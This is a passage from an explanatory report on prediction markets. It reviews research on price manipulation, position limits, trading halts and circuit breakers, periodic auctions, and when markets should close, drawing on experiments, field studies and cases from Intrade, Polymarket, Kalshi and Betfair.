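In an experiment reported in *Can Manipulators Mislead Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues had observers who did not trade forecast an asset's value from its market price. Some traders cared what the observers forecast and tried to mislead them, but the forecasts showed no sign of getting worse. By contrast, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) found in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* that with manipulators present, prices carried no information and inexperienced observers'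 forecasts tended to point the wrong way.

*Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, has the cleanest laboratory measure of the damage from manipulation. Each of the 14 sessions had eight traders and four "managers". One of three states was true, and the experimenters told each half of the traders about a different false state, so that together they could identify the true one. The traders spent two minutes trading three securities, one for each state. The managers then saw the prices and voted on a policy. In some rounds, two traders earned a large bonus if the managers chose a particular wrong policy.

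Without manipulators, the security for the true state had the highest price in over 90% of markets. When two of the eight traders were manipulators, this fell to 75% if everyone knew they were there, and to 68% if people knew only that there was a 50% chance of manipulators.

The experiment's rules also restricted the traders who might have corrected the price. Everyone began with the same amount of money and five units of each security, and nobody could sell units they did not own. A trader who thought a security overpriced could sell only a few units, much as a position limit lets a sceptic buy only a few No contracts. This restriction may explain some of the manipulators' success, though Choo and colleagues did not test that.

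### Deliberate pushes in real markets

Field experiments involve real traders, but the researcher doesn't control the true outcome. In an early one, Colin Camerer (1998) placed large racetrack bets on randomly chosen horses, cancelled them about 12 minutes later, and compared the odds with those of similar horses he had left alone. The effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. Cancelling the bets removed their direct effect, so the result shows mainly that other bettors didn't follow a false signal. It is weaker evidence about whether they would have corrected the odds had the bets stayed in place.

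Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, left their bets in the market. During the 2000 presidential campaign they made 11 rounds of trades on the Iowa Electronic Markets, about ten days apart. They used a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose which side to take, so the trades carried no information. They traded late in the evening, when few people were watching. Altogether they traded $3,116, about 2% of the market's volume. Iowa ran one contract on who would win the popular vote and another on the candidates' vote shares. In seven rounds they traded only one of the two, so the other could serve as a comparison.

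On average, the price rose by about 4% of its value in the first half hour, lost half of that gain within two hours, and returned to its starting level within twelve. The comparison price barely moved, so traders do not seem to have treated the purchases as news. When Rhode and Strumpf pushed the prices of both contracts at once, as someone with inside knowledge would, the effect lasted about a day.

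Iowa's $500 limit applied to everyone in that experiment. A typical push on the winner contract used $240. One other trader could have reversed it without reaching the limit, and the market had about a thousand active traders. The experiment shows that traders can correct a manipulator who is under the same position limit when they have public information to trade on. Still, 11 rounds are a small sample, and prices move considerably for other reasons over a few days.

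Rhode and Strumpf also studied attempts that they did not stage. In October 2004 a single trader on the exchange TradeSports drove the price of George W. Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 cents in three minutes. Within about three more minutes, the effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The trader used about $20,000 and would have lost over a tenth of it by buying the contracts back at once. The attack also earned coverage in the *Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement cost $200,000, so it was cheap publicity whatever happened to the price afterwards.

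Rhode and Strumpf's oldest evidence comes from New York, where people, including party officials, bet openly on elections between 1880 and 1944. They found 46 newspaper accusations of foul play, 19 of which alleged attempts to move the odds with money. In presidential races, the odds jumped about 3.5 cents on the day of an alleged attempt and returned to their earlier range within two days. Odds in state and city contests seem to have taken longer to recover. But these are only accusations, and news may have caused some of the jumps.

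### Pushes that lasted 60 days

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a much larger experiment and found lasting effects. They used Manifold, a site where users create their own markets and bet a play currency called mana. At the time, users could turn 100 mana into a $1 donation to charity, but they couldn't turn mana back into cash. Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. In the first, they bought Yes until the price rose five percentage points. In the second, they bought No until it fell five points, and in the third they did nothing.

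The gap between the first two groups was 10 points immediately after the trades, 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Because markets were randomly assigned to go up or down, other news can't explain the difference.

Prices recovered faster in some markets than in others, here measured by how much of the push had disappeared after a week:

| Type of market | Share of the push gone after a week |
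|---|---|
| All markets | 25% |
| More traders than the median | 33% |
| Fewer traders than the median | 17% |
| More trading volume than the median | 31% |
| Less trading volume than the median | 19% |
| Question also on Metaculus, a forecasting site | 47% |
| Question not on Metaculus | 23% |

The contrasts for Metaculus and the number of traders are only weakly significant. The contrast for total volume is not significant, although volume over the previous 24 hours has a clearer effect. Markets with more traders may also differ in other ways. Still, the Metaculus contrast fits the theory, because traders who can see an outside estimate have less reason to treat the market price as evidence. In simulations by Rasooly and Rozzi, a push became permanent when traders adopted the market price as their own belief.

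Even without such learning, the simulated price did not fully recover. With 11 traders of equal and limited wealth, a push from 50 to 55 cents faded by only about 40%, because the sceptics ran out of money they were willing to risk. The price recovered more when there were more traders. A position limit reduces how much each sceptic can bet, so a market with limits needs more sceptics to undo the same push.

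Small rewards for correction probably explain much of the persistence. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market in which a five-point push would have cost more than 200 mana, or $2. In a market that starts at 50% with 1,000 Yes and 1,000 No shares in reserve, the push costs about 105 mana. Someone who knew that the original price was right could expect to gain about 5 mana by reversing it, which is worth five cents as a charity donation.

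An obvious objection to the Manifold results is that they came from markets using play money, called mana. In late 2024 the site introduced markets in "sweepcash", which users could exchange for dollars at close to one for one. Rasooly and Rozzi registered a follow-up on 110 of these markets, pushing prices four points up or down. The gap between the markets pushed up and those pushed down began at 8 points and shrank substantially over six days, but never closed. Among markets with trading in the previous 24 hours, about 43% of the push disappeared in sweepcash and 51% in mana. The samples are too small to show whether these rates differ. Manifold shut most sweepcash markets on the day the data collection was due to end.

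Using real money made no obvious difference, but the stakes were still small. The average push cost $15.72, so a trader who reversed one at a price near 50 cents would have earned about 60 cents. Neither experiment shows what happens when a correction is worth thousands of dollars. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that the same price change might last longer in a very large market, because undoing it would strain traders' budgets and an expensive trade looks better informed.

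An $850 position limit can't prevent someone from pushing the price in these markets, because a trade of $2 or $16 is enough to move it. Large exchanges have thinly traded contracts too, so the same can happen there.

### How much capital a manipulator needs

*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) uses an agent-based simulation, in which programmed traders follow simple rules. It has 100 traders with good private signals about an election and one "whale" whose estimate is ten points too high and never changes. The whale needed about 40% of all the money in the market, or about 67 times an average trader's budget, to cause a meaningful error.

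The 40% figure is easy to over-read. The mathematics in the same study gives a simple rule for where the price settles:

price error = whale's share of the money × whale's error

Under this rule, a trader moves the price by their share of the money times the error in their estimate. A trader with 40% of the money and an estimate ten points too high therefore moves the price four points. Even a small share has some effect, and a manipulator can increase that effect by trading as if the event were certain. When the right price is 50 cents, that is an error of 50 points, so a manipulator with 10% of the money can move the price five points.

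Mild herding, in which traders moved their own estimates partway towards the market price, made little difference to how quickly the price recovered. In the extreme case, where traders copied the price outright, recovery slowed and the price swung back and forth.

The study recommends considering limits on trade sizes or budgets "where enforceable". This follows from its model, in which a cap would restrict the whale but not the small traders. But the simulated traders receive their information free and never have to decide whether to do research, so the simulation can't show the harm that a cap does in Hanson and Oprea's model. It fits an election with abundant public polling better than a question that few people have studied.

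### The Romney buyer and the French trader

In 2012 one account on the Irish exchange Intrade lost almost $7 million betting on Mitt Romney. Rothschild and Sethi (2015) call it Trader B in *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, which uses records of every trade with account numbers in place of names. The account supplied about a quarter of the money bet on Romney over the whole campaign and a third in the last two weeks.

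On Election Day, Trader B posted standing orders on Intrade to buy Romney at around 28 to 30 cents per dollar of payout and to sell Barack Obama at around 70. Other traders had to fill those orders before the price could move past them. From 7:30 to 9 p.m. Eastern time, Trader B spent more than $375,000 holding prices at these levels while Obama's price rose on Betfair. The orders stopped at 9 p.m., as the polls closed in Colorado, the last swing state. Obama's price on Intrade jumped to the Betfair level almost at once.

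At 7:30, breaking through Trader B's orders would have taken over $100,000. Nobody could transfer new money to Intrade at short notice, so only money already on the exchange could correct the price. This in effect capped how much traders who disagreed with Trader B could bet, although Trader B's own stake was very large.

Rothschild and Sethi consider several motives for buying Romney on Intrade. Obama contracts were cheaper on Intrade than on Betfair, so someone profiting from the gap between the exchanges would have bought Obama there. Hedging against a fall in share prices also seems unlikely, because shares moved little with Obama's chances that year, and if anything in the wrong direction for such a hedge. The buyer may have sincerely believed in Romney's chances, but could have bought Romney more cheaply on Betfair, if able to use it. Rothschild and Sethi think it more plausible that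 the buyer was trying to keep up donations, morale and turnout. They doubt that this worked, since anyone could compare Intrade's price with Betfair's, and people were discussing the odd orders online that afternoon.

In October 2024, a Polymarket trader bet on Donald Trump through several accounts, which raised Trump's price and led the press to speculate about manipulation. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* puts the position at $45 million and describes the rise as temporary. Polymarket investigated and said the buyer was a French national acting on personal views of the election. The trader told the *Wall Street Journal* that the aim was profit, and after the election described commissioning private polls that asked people how they expected their neighbours to vote.

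If that account is right, this trader did what Hanson and Oprea's informed traders do. The research cost money, and a large position was the only way to earn it back. With Trump at 60 cents, an $850 stake would have won at most $567, far less than the price of a poll. Trump's victory doesn't prove the polls were good, since the trader would have won the same bet with bad ones.

An outsider would have struggled to tell these traders apart by their orders, because both bought one side heavily and held on. The clearest warning sign in 2012 was the price on another exchange, which Intrade's price didn't follow because of Trader B's orders. In 2024 Polymarket's price stayed within a few points of Kalshi's on average, although traders on one exchange may have copied prices on the other.

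A position limit would have stopped Trader B from holding up Romney's price alone, but it would also have kept the French trader's research out of the market.

### Getting around a limit

A position limit applies to a person, but one person can trade through several accounts, so an exchange that does not check identities can hardly enforce it. The French trader's several accounts broke no limit, because Polymarket had none, but they show how easily one buyer can look like several.

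On exchanges that check identities, a manipulator has to recruit other people to get around the limit, which may not be difficult. Matching the $375,000 that Trader B spent on election night would take about 440 people at PredictIt's former limit of $850, or 107 at its present limit of $3,500. PredictIt applies its limit to each contract, so a supporter could stake the maximum on Romney and again against Obama, and about 54 people could then have supplied the whole sum. The $20,000 attack on TradeSports in 2004 would have needed only six stakes of $3,500.

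Choo and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Hansen, Schmidt and Strobel of a German political party that openly called on its supporters to raise its price in a political stock market. Each supporter in such a campaign can stay within a personal limit. Limits on individuals therefore work better against a lone trader with nobody to recruit than against a party or company with many loyal people.

Weak enforcement may also deter informed traders more than manipulators. An informed trader opens extra accounts to earn a profit, which the exchange can withhold if it finds out. A manipulator already expects to lose money on the bet, so the threat of losing the winnings matters less, though prosecution and exclusion threaten both.

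### When people stop trusting the price

A manipulator can do harm without moving the price if people who rely on it start to suspect manipulation. Choo and colleagues designed their experiment to measure this. A manager earned 400 points if the group chose the right policy, lost 400 if it chose a wrong one, and earned 100 if it kept the status quo. Following the market earned more points on average than keeping the status quo if the highest price indicated the right policy more than 62.5% of the time.

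When managers knew only that there was a 50% chance of manipulators, and there were none, prices were as reliable as ever. Managers still missed 37% of the available gain because they often refused to vote with the price. When manipulators did take part, the highest price was right 68% or 75% of the time, so following it would have earned an expected 144 or 200 points, against 100 for the status quo. But managers often ignored it or voted for something else, and on average they earned less than if they had disregarded the market altogether.

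The payoffs explain some of the caution. At 68% accuracy, the expected gain over the status quo is only 44 points, with a 32% chance of losing 400, so a cautious person might reasonably decline. Declining is much harder to justify above 90% accuracy, where the expected payoff is at least 320 points.

A position limit might help here even where it doesn't improve accuracy, because an observer who knows that nobody can hold more than $3,500 has less reason to suspect that a billionaire is behind the price. Choo and colleagues did not vary the limit, so the size of that benefit is unknown. Polymarket offers a different remedy. Its trades settle on a public blockchain, so anyone can see what each account holds. In 2024 this let outsiders spot the large purchases of Trump contracts within days, but the records did not show the buyer's motive.

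## Pausing trading when news breaks

A trading halt stops everyone, including the people who would correct a wrong price, while a position limit restrains one trader at a time. Stock exchanges worked out the reasons for halting first, and only some of them apply to event contracts.

### What exchanges do now

| Kind of stop | What sets it off | Where it is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | The price moves by a set amount | Stock exchanges |
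| News halt | An official decides that news or suspect trading calls for a stop | Stock exchanges, Kalshi |
| Suspension at a known event | Kick-off, a goal, a red card | Betfair |
| Order delay | Any order that would trade at once | Betfair during matches; Polymarket in some sports, crypto and finance markets |
| Maintenance or outage | Scheduled work or a failure | All of them |

CFTC regulations require a licensed exchange to have controls that can pause trading, but let the exchange choose the conditions. Kalshi describes its rule in *Fractional Shares* (2026), a filing to the CFTC. Kalshi's chief executive or chief regulatory officer can declare a market irregularity and halt trading, and the exchange can also halt a market to reduce the risk of price distortion. It must post an explanation within 24 hours. The rule doesn't specify a price move that triggers a halt. It also lets Kalshi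 suspend a contract temporarily or delay orders during live events, if it gives notice.

The emergency rule in Kalshi (2025), the exchange's rulebook, covers any attempt to manipulate a contract. In an emergency, an official may suspend trading, change position limits, move the closing date, or cancel the contract and return the stakes. Someone holding a contract through an emergency halt therefore can't be sure it will resume on the same terms.

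Kalshi trades around the clock except for two hours of maintenance early on Thursdays, according to its *What are trading hours?*, which also announced a ten-minute emergency stop on 1 March 2026. When Kalshi pauses a single contract, it cancels all standing orders before trading resumes. In an exchange-wide stop, it leaves them on the book by default, according to its *Maintenance and Pauses*. Traders can withdraw their orders during scheduled maintenance, but not during an outage. If news breaks during an outage, anyone with an old order on the book risks having a faster trader fill it before they can cancel it when the exchange reopens. Traders can avoid this by setting the order to cancel automatically when a pause begins.

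Polymarket relies on short delays. In its cryptocurrency markets, it holds any order that would trade immediately, and the trader can't cancel the order during the delay, according to Polymarket's *Order Lifecycle*. Polymarket (2026) cut this delay from 250 to 50 milliseconds on 17 August and raised it to 150 milliseconds 18 days later, so it was apparently still looking for the right length. The delay in its sports markets is three seconds, with one second on trial for American basketball and baseball, according to its help page *Limit Orders*. Polymarket also cancels all standing orders in a sports market when the game officially starts, though it warns that start times can shift and leave orders exposed.

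Betfair delays bets by a few seconds during a match. It suspends a football market after a goal, a penalty award or a red card, and cancels any bets that nobody has accepted.

Regulators can also stop trading. In November 2026 the CFTC ordered Kalshi to stop offering contracts on which words Donald Trump would say on certain dates, according to CBS News' *Kalshi pauses Trump "mention markets" in response to CFTC order* (2026). Earlier that year, Kalshi's own surveillance had flagged suspected insider trading in such markets, some of it connected with the president's teleprompter, Reuters' *Kalshi suspends Trump speech wagers on US regulatory order* (2026) reports. The order dealt with people who know the answer in advance, while the other stops deal mostly with the minutes or seconds after the answer becomes public.

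### Time to find a buyer, and protection for old orders

*Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers* (Greenwald and Stein, 1991) makes the classic argument for halts. In a fast market, a buyer doesn't know at what price an order will go through. Suppose a wave of selling takes a contract from 60 cents to 45, and a buyer thinks it is worth 55. An order sent now may fill at 45, or at 58 if other buyers get there first. Cautious buyers therefore hold back or buy less, and with so little demand the price falls further than almost anyone thinks it should. A halt gives buyers time to arrive and lets the exchange publish how far sell orders exceed buy orders, so buyers know more about the price they will pay.

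A buyer can also avoid the 58-cent purchase by naming a maximum price. Every order on Polymarket has a price limit, even a "market order," which is priced to trade immediately. Greenwald and Stein wrote after the crash of October 1987, when stock orders could take a long time to go through and traders often didn't know the current price. Exchanges now report trades in well under a second, so this uncertainty is smaller, but some remains.

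The other argument for a pause is that it protects people who have left orders on the book. Suppose someone offers to sell 1,000 Yes contracts at 32 cents each on a minister resigning this month, and the minister resigns. Each contract is now worth $1. The first person to read the news can buy all 1,000 for $320 and collect $1,000, and the $680 gain comes from the person who left the offer. Traders call this sniping. Market makers who expect to be sniped will widen the spread or leave.

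A halt that cancels standing orders prevents makers' losses to snipers if it comes in time. A short delay on incoming orders can do the same without stopping trade. The sniper's order waits three seconds and can't be withdrawn, while the maker can still cancel the offer. Three seconds may be enough for a person watching the match. A delay of 150 milliseconds protects only makers who use software. That suits the cryptocurrency markets, where the news is a price on another exchange that a program can read.

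Delays also hurt ordinary takers in a less obvious way. The maker cancels if the price moves in the taker's favour during the three seconds, and lets the trade go through if it moves against the taker. Takers' orders are therefore more likely to fill when the price has moved against them. A delay shifts some of the adverse selection from the maker to the taker, and a longer delay shifts more.

Polymarket also pays makers to keep quoting during live events. For the US college basketball tournament in spring 2026, it offered rewards for quotes on the winner of a game at a rate of $60,000 a day during play, compared with $7,500 in the two days before. The eightfold difference suggests it is much harder to keep quotes on the book when news can arrive at any second.

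### The rush to get out first

Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, pointed out that traders can anticipate a circuit breaker and trade before it triggers. Suppose a contract opens at 50 cents and the exchange halts trading if the price falls to 40. At 42 cents, a holder who planned to sell later in the day may sell now for fear of being locked in. If enough holders do this, the price falls to 40 and triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. In Subrahmanyam's model, it can make prices more volatile and a halt more likely. In a version with two markets, traders move from the main market to the other one.

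*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing) gives a more specific reason for the rush. In its model, optimistic investors borrow to buy shares from pessimistic ones. While trading is open, the optimists can always repay their loans by selling a little each time the price falls. During a halt they can't sell, and a large fall before trading reopens could leave them unable to repay. They must therefore sell the shares they bought with borrowed money before the halt starts. Only the pessimists are there to buy, so at the halt the price falls to what they think the shares are worth. Investors anticipate this, so the price becomes more volatile as it nears the level that triggers a halt.

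From 4 January 2016, China's stock exchanges paused trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index of large companies moved 5%, and closed for the day if it moved 7%. On the first day, the index hit the 5% limit, and about seven minutes after trading resumed it hit 7%. On 7 January it hit both limits again, and the market closed about half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the scheme that evening, after four days.

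The second fall was fast, as the magnet effect predicts. But investors had other reasons to sell that week, since the yuan was falling and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The triggers were also only two percentage points apart, leaving very little room to trade after the first halt. The episode is good evidence against that design but weaker evidence against circuit breakers in general.

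### Measured effects in stocks

Lee, Ready and Seguin (1994), in *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts*, compared halts in individual stocks with periods when trading continued, matched on time of day, length and size of price move. On the first full day after a halt, trading volume was 230% higher than after the comparison periods, and volatility was 50% to 115% higher. The extra volatility faded within hours, while the extra volume lasted into the third day.

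These halts did not calm the market. But officials chose when to halt trading, and they may have done so when they expected the most trouble. Matching on the price move can't correct for that. The study also controlled for press coverage, which accounted for part of the effect but not all of it.

*How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) uses Nasdaq's order records to compare individual US stocks that were automatically paused with similar stocks that kept trading. Volatility and spreads were higher after the pause, but traders kept submitting orders during it, which helped the market find a new price before trading resumed. So a pause can be useful if traders can keep submitting orders and see something of what others are submitting. On Kalshi, nobody can place or amend an order during a pause.

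Both studies looked at stocks, which never pay out a final true value, so researchers can measure how volatile their prices are but can't easily measure how wrong they were. Event contracts resolve to a known outcome, so an exchange could compare Brier scores with and without halts.

### What carries over to event contracts

The results of the model by Chen and colleagues depend mostly on borrowing, and most event contracts involve none. Someone who buys at 60 cents can't lose more than that, so they won't face a demand for extra money during a halt and don't have to sell before one starts. Some traders would still hurry, such as a market maker who doesn't want to hold a large position overnight, or someone offsetting a bet on one exchange with the opposite bet on another. But the fear of being trapped is milder when traders can lose only what they have already paid.

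A price trigger also fits event contracts badly because they end with a large jump. A 10% move in a day is unusual for a stock, but a contract on a minister's resignation is supposed to go from 32 cents to almost $1 when the minister resigns. A ten-cent circuit breaker would halt trading just as the answer became clear. A percentage trigger is no better, because a move from 2 cents to 4 doubles the price but changes the probability by only two points.

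Stale orders are the strongest reason to pause trading, and they affect accuracy as well as the traders who placed them. In *Is Liquidity Related to Prediction Market Efficiency?*, Tetlock (2007) recorded prices and standing orders every half hour on the exchange TradeSports between March 2003 and October 2006. The contracts covered one-day events such as a baseball game or the day's close of the Dow Jones index. Tetlock measured how easy each contract was to trade by its spread, the number of contracts on offer, and its trading volume. The contracts that were easier to trade had a favourite–longshot bias at least as large as the others.

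Tetlock also found that prices moved towards the outcome more slowly when a contract was easier to trade. Market makers withdraw when they expect news, which could distort a simple comparison, so Tetlock used a series of rule changes in autumn 2004, when TradeSports cut some fees and reduced its smallest price step to a tenth of its former size. Trading became easier in the financial contracts and harder in the sports ones. Prices then responded more slowly to news in the financial contracts and faster in the sports contracts. For a contract priced at 55 that would end at 100, halving the spread from four points to two on average kept the price from reaching 60 in the next half hour.

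Those estimates depend on the rule changes having no other effect on how fast prices moved, which is debatable. For example, a lower fee also makes smaller errors worth correcting. The size of the effect, but not its direction, also varied with the period Tetlock chose.

Trading records suggest that old standing orders slow the price's response to news. Tetlock called a moment informative if the event was under way and the last three trades had come within a minute. Standing orders that traded at those moments lost more than 1% of the contract's full value on average, or about a cent on a $1 contract, apparently because their owners weren't watching closely enough to withdraw them. These orders slow a price rise because someone has to buy everything on offer at 55 cents, for example, before the price can go higher. In quiet periods before the event, standing orders made 0.77% in sports and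 1.12% in finance, and they stopped random purchases from moving the price.

Cancelling existing orders when news arrives is probably better for accuracy than halting trade. Both remove outdated orders, but a halt also shuts out traders who have read the news and could set the new price at once. The delays on Betfair and Polymarket fall somewhere in between, because they remove old orders only if their owners cancel them in time.

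Croxson and Reade (2014), in *Information and Efficiency: Goal Arrival in Soccer Betting*, tested how well prices recover after such a pause in trading by studying Betfair prices after football goals scored just before half-time. Betting continues during the 15-minute break, but almost no further news arrives. Any drift in the price would therefore mean that the market had not fully absorbed the goal. They found no drift, because prices had adjusted quickly and completely.

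Betfair suspends its markets for every goal, so the study can't show how prices would have behaved without the suspension. It does suggest that a brief suspension after a goal does little lasting harm. Goals are easier to price than political news because everyone agrees on what a goal is, and thousands of earlier matches show how much one changes the odds.

### Three shocks in one summer

*Political Shocks and Price Discovery in Prediction Markets* (Tsang and Yang, 2026) examines Polymarket's market on the 2024 US presidential election around three news events, using five-minute prices from two hours before each event to four hours after it.

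| Event | Largest move in Trump's price | Move after four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Debate between Joe Biden and Trump, 28 June | Up about 11 cents | Up 2 cents |
| Attempt to assassinate Trump, 13 July | Up about 11 cents | Most of the rise remained |
| Biden's withdrawal, 21 July | Down about 4 cents | Down about 2 cents |

A ten-cent circuit breaker would have stopped trading after the debate and after the shooting, but not after Biden's withdrawal, which produced the heaviest two-way trading of the three. The sizes of the first two jumps don't indicate which one would last.

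The balance of buying and selling would not have helped an official decide in the first few minutes whether to pause trading either, because trading was one-sided at first after both the debate and the shooting and became more balanced only later. Tsang and Yang measured this balance with an index that equals 1 when purchases and sales are the same size and 0 when all the trading is on one side. If traders buy $80,000 of contracts and sell $20,000, the index is 1 − 60,000/100,000, or 0.4.

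After the shooting, the price kept moving in the same direction for a while before settling, as though traders were still working out the new level, but after the debate it mostly reversed. Tsang and Yang read the reversal as a sign that buying pressure in a thin market had pushed the price too far. Alternatively, traders may have needed a few hours to take in that a bad night for Biden made the Democrats more likely to replace him, as well as making Trump more likely to beat him. Kamala Harris's price did begin to rise well before Biden withdrew. Under either reading, a pause after the debate might have helped if it had given people time to think or to bring money in.

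But there is little sign that the market was short of counterparties, the problem Greenwald and Stein's halt is meant to solve. Many new traders entered after the shooting and after Biden's withdrawal, and a given imbalance of orders moved the price less than it had before the news. A halt of ordinary length, such as 15 minutes, would also have ended before the endorsements that followed. Elon Musk endorsed Trump 34 minutes after the shooting, and Biden endorsed Harris 27 minutes after withdrawing.

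### What a reader sees during a halt

A halted market still displays a number, usually the last price, and people keep quoting it. The error in that number depends on when the halt began. Suppose a contract stands at 60 cents when news arrives, and the market would jump to 71 if left open. Suppose also that the right new probability is 71% in half of such cases, as after the shooting, and 62% in the other half, as after the debate.

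If an official halts trading before the price moves, readers see 60% throughout. The price's squared error, which is the amount it adds to the expected Brier score, is 0.0121 if the jump to 71% was right and 0.0004 if it was mistaken and the correct probability was 62%. If the two cases are equally likely, the average is 0.0063. With trading open, readers see 71%, and the errors are 0 and 0.0081, an average of 0.0041. The frozen price has a lower average error only if more than about 61% of such jumps are mistaken.

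A circuit breaker does worse than this when the price jump is a mistake, which is the case it is meant for. It halts trading only after the price has moved ten cents, so the displayed price freezes at 70%, close to the top of the jump. The mistaken price then stays on display for the whole halt because the sellers who would have corrected it can't trade.

If another exchange lists the same contract and stays open, readers can use its price. In Subrahmanyam's model, traders move there too. That price is less useful when the other exchanges normally follow the halted one. In the 2024 campaign, most new information reached prices first on Polymarket or Betfair, so a halt on either might have left the remaining exchanges with less information. An exchange could easily reduce the harm by replacing the displayed price with a notice that trading has stopped and the time of the last trade.

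### Auctions at regular intervals

Another way to deal with stale orders is to trade only at set intervals, which removes the need for special halts. The exchange collects orders for a fixed period and then carries out as many trades as possible at one price. Large stock exchanges already open and close the day with an auction of this kind. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, proposed running these auctions one after another throughout the day. They showed that price gaps between two investments tracking the same US share index lasted a median of 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. Traders had spent heavily to become faster, but the typical profit from a gap had hardly changed, so the money had gone into competing for the same profits.

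Suppose a contract trades at around 40 cents until news raises the event's probability to 70%. A seller who hasn't seen the news still has 500 contracts on offer at 42 cents. In continuous trading, the fastest buyer takes them all, for an expected gain of $140 at the seller's expense. An auction gives other buyers time to bid. Three bids arrive, for 400 contracts at 70 cents, 300 at 68 and 300 at 66, and two more sellers offer 200 contracts at 68 cents and 300 at 71.

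| Price | Contracts buyers want | Contracts sellers offer | Contracts that trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 cents | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| 67 cents | 700 | 500 | 500 |
| 68 cents | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| 69 cents | 400 | 700 | 400 |

The auction sets a single price of 68 cents because the most contracts can trade at that price. The seller with the old offer receives 68 cents instead of 42 and loses $10 instead of $140. Buyers who arrive before the auction gain nothing by being first, so they have to compete on price, which protects the seller who wasn't watching.

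The protection is weaker in a market with few traders. If only the first buyer had turned up, wanting 500 contracts at up to 70 cents, all 500 could trade at any price from 42 to 70 cents. The exchange would need a rule for choosing the price. Taking the midpoint would give the seller 56 cents, which is still better than 42. A known auction time may also help buyers and sellers find each other when there are few of them.

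Market makers could reasonably object to long intervals between auctions. In continuous trading, a maker can sell ten contracts and raise the price if the buyer comes back for more. With one auction a day, the maker has to offer a large quantity without that warning and would probably ask for a wider margin. If traders can see orders as they arrive, they also have a reason to wait until the last second, or to post false orders and withdraw them. An exchange can discourage false orders by forbidding cancellations shortly before the auction.

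The interval between auctions also determines how old the price can get. An hourly auction would rule out betting on a live match, and after an event like the shooting, readers could be looking at a price up to an hour old. A one-second auction would remove most of the advantage that faster machines have over slower ones, but it wouldn't help someone who checks the market twice a day. For a question that will take months to settle, few readers need a price newer than that morning's, and a daily auction would give them one price that reflects all the day's orders.

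## When trading should close

Trading resumes after a halt, but the last price before the close is final. An exchange can close a market before the event, as a racetrack does when the race starts. It can also keep trading open until the result is public, as Polymarket did with its contract on whether the United States would strike Iran by 28 February 2026. Or it can close at a moment nobody knows in advance, as some auctions do.

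If trading stops before the event, the last price is a forecast. If trading continues until the result is public, the last price is close to $0 or $1, so anyone who wants a forecast has to use an earlier price. The closing time can also affect trading long before the market closes.

### Trade now or wait

*Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) studies a market with two traders, Alice and Bob, and Hanson's automated market maker. Alice trades, Bob trades, Alice trades again, and the market closes. Someone who trades only once does best by moving the price to their honest estimate. Alice trades twice, so her first trade also affects what Bob believes, and she can profit from any mistake he then makes.

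Whether she gains by misleading him depends on how her information fits with his. Take two markets in which the constant b is 100. The question in one is whether a factory used good materials, and the price starts at 50 cents. Alice and Bob have each run a separate test that gives the right answer 80% of the time. In the other, each has privately seen the toss of a fair coin, and the contract pays $1 if both coins landed heads. Its price starts at 25 cents. If each person trades once, honestly, their expected profits are:

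| Market | Trading first | Trading second |
|---|---|---|
| Two tests of the same materials | $19.27 | $12.65 |
| Two coins that must both be heads | $21.58 | $34.66 |

The two tests are substitutes because each reveals much of what the other would, so whoever trades first is paid for the information the tests share. The coins are complements because each is worth more to someone who also knows the other. If Alice's coin is heads and she honestly moves the price to 50 cents, Bob can work out what she saw and then knows the answer for certain.

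Chen and colleagues treat signals as substitutes when they are independent of each other once the true answer is fixed, as the errors of the two tests are. In that case the only equilibrium (a set of strategies that nobody gains by abandoning) is for everyone to trade honestly at the first opportunity. This holds for any finite number of traders and rounds.

Honest trading is not an equilibrium in the coin example. Say Alice's coin is tails, so she knows the contract is worthless. If she sells it down to zero at once, she earns $28.77. But she could pretend to have heads and buy until the price reaches 50 cents, which would lose her $40.55. If Bob believes her and his own coin is heads, he pushes the price almost to $1, and she can then sell at that price.

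Bob will expect this. Chen and colleagues work out the equilibrium when Alice's first trade must either be honest or suggest that she has heads. With fair coins, an Alice who has tails bluffs a third of the time, and a Bob who has heads stops buying when the price reaches 75 cents. A bluff then earns her $138.63 on her second trade half the time, and she ends up with $28.77 on average, the same as if she had traded honestly.

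Alice's bluffing distorts the price partway through trading. After her first purchase the price is 50 cents, but given how often she bluffs, the chance of two heads is only 37.5%. On her last trade she gains nothing by bluffing, so she moves the price to the correct value.

In *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*, Gao, Zhang and Chen found that when there are more traders and their signals are independent, like the coins, traders hold back their information. A trader whose last turn comes after someone else's reveals nothing until the other person can no longer respond. They also describe a laboratory experiment by Jian and Sami (2010), in which people who all knew the order of trading in advance behaved much as the theory predicts. Real exchanges set no such order, so the experiment is a weaker guide to how people trade on them.

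Pieces of information about something already settled but unknown tend to be substitutes. Chen and colleagues give the example of a market on whether a manufacturer used poor materials, in which each customer knows whether their own purchase broke. Facts that jointly produce the outcome, like votes in an election, tend to be complements. Many questions mix the two, and the theory is much less informative about those.

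An operator can weaken the incentive to wait by shrinking all gains and losses by a fixed proportion in each later round. Chen and colleagues prove that with two traders and independent signals, the price then converges exponentially to the estimate based on both traders' information. In *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, Ghoneim and Williamson (2012) designed markets in which honest trading is best whatever the signals, but the operator has to accept a larger possible loss.

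### Does the information come out before the close?

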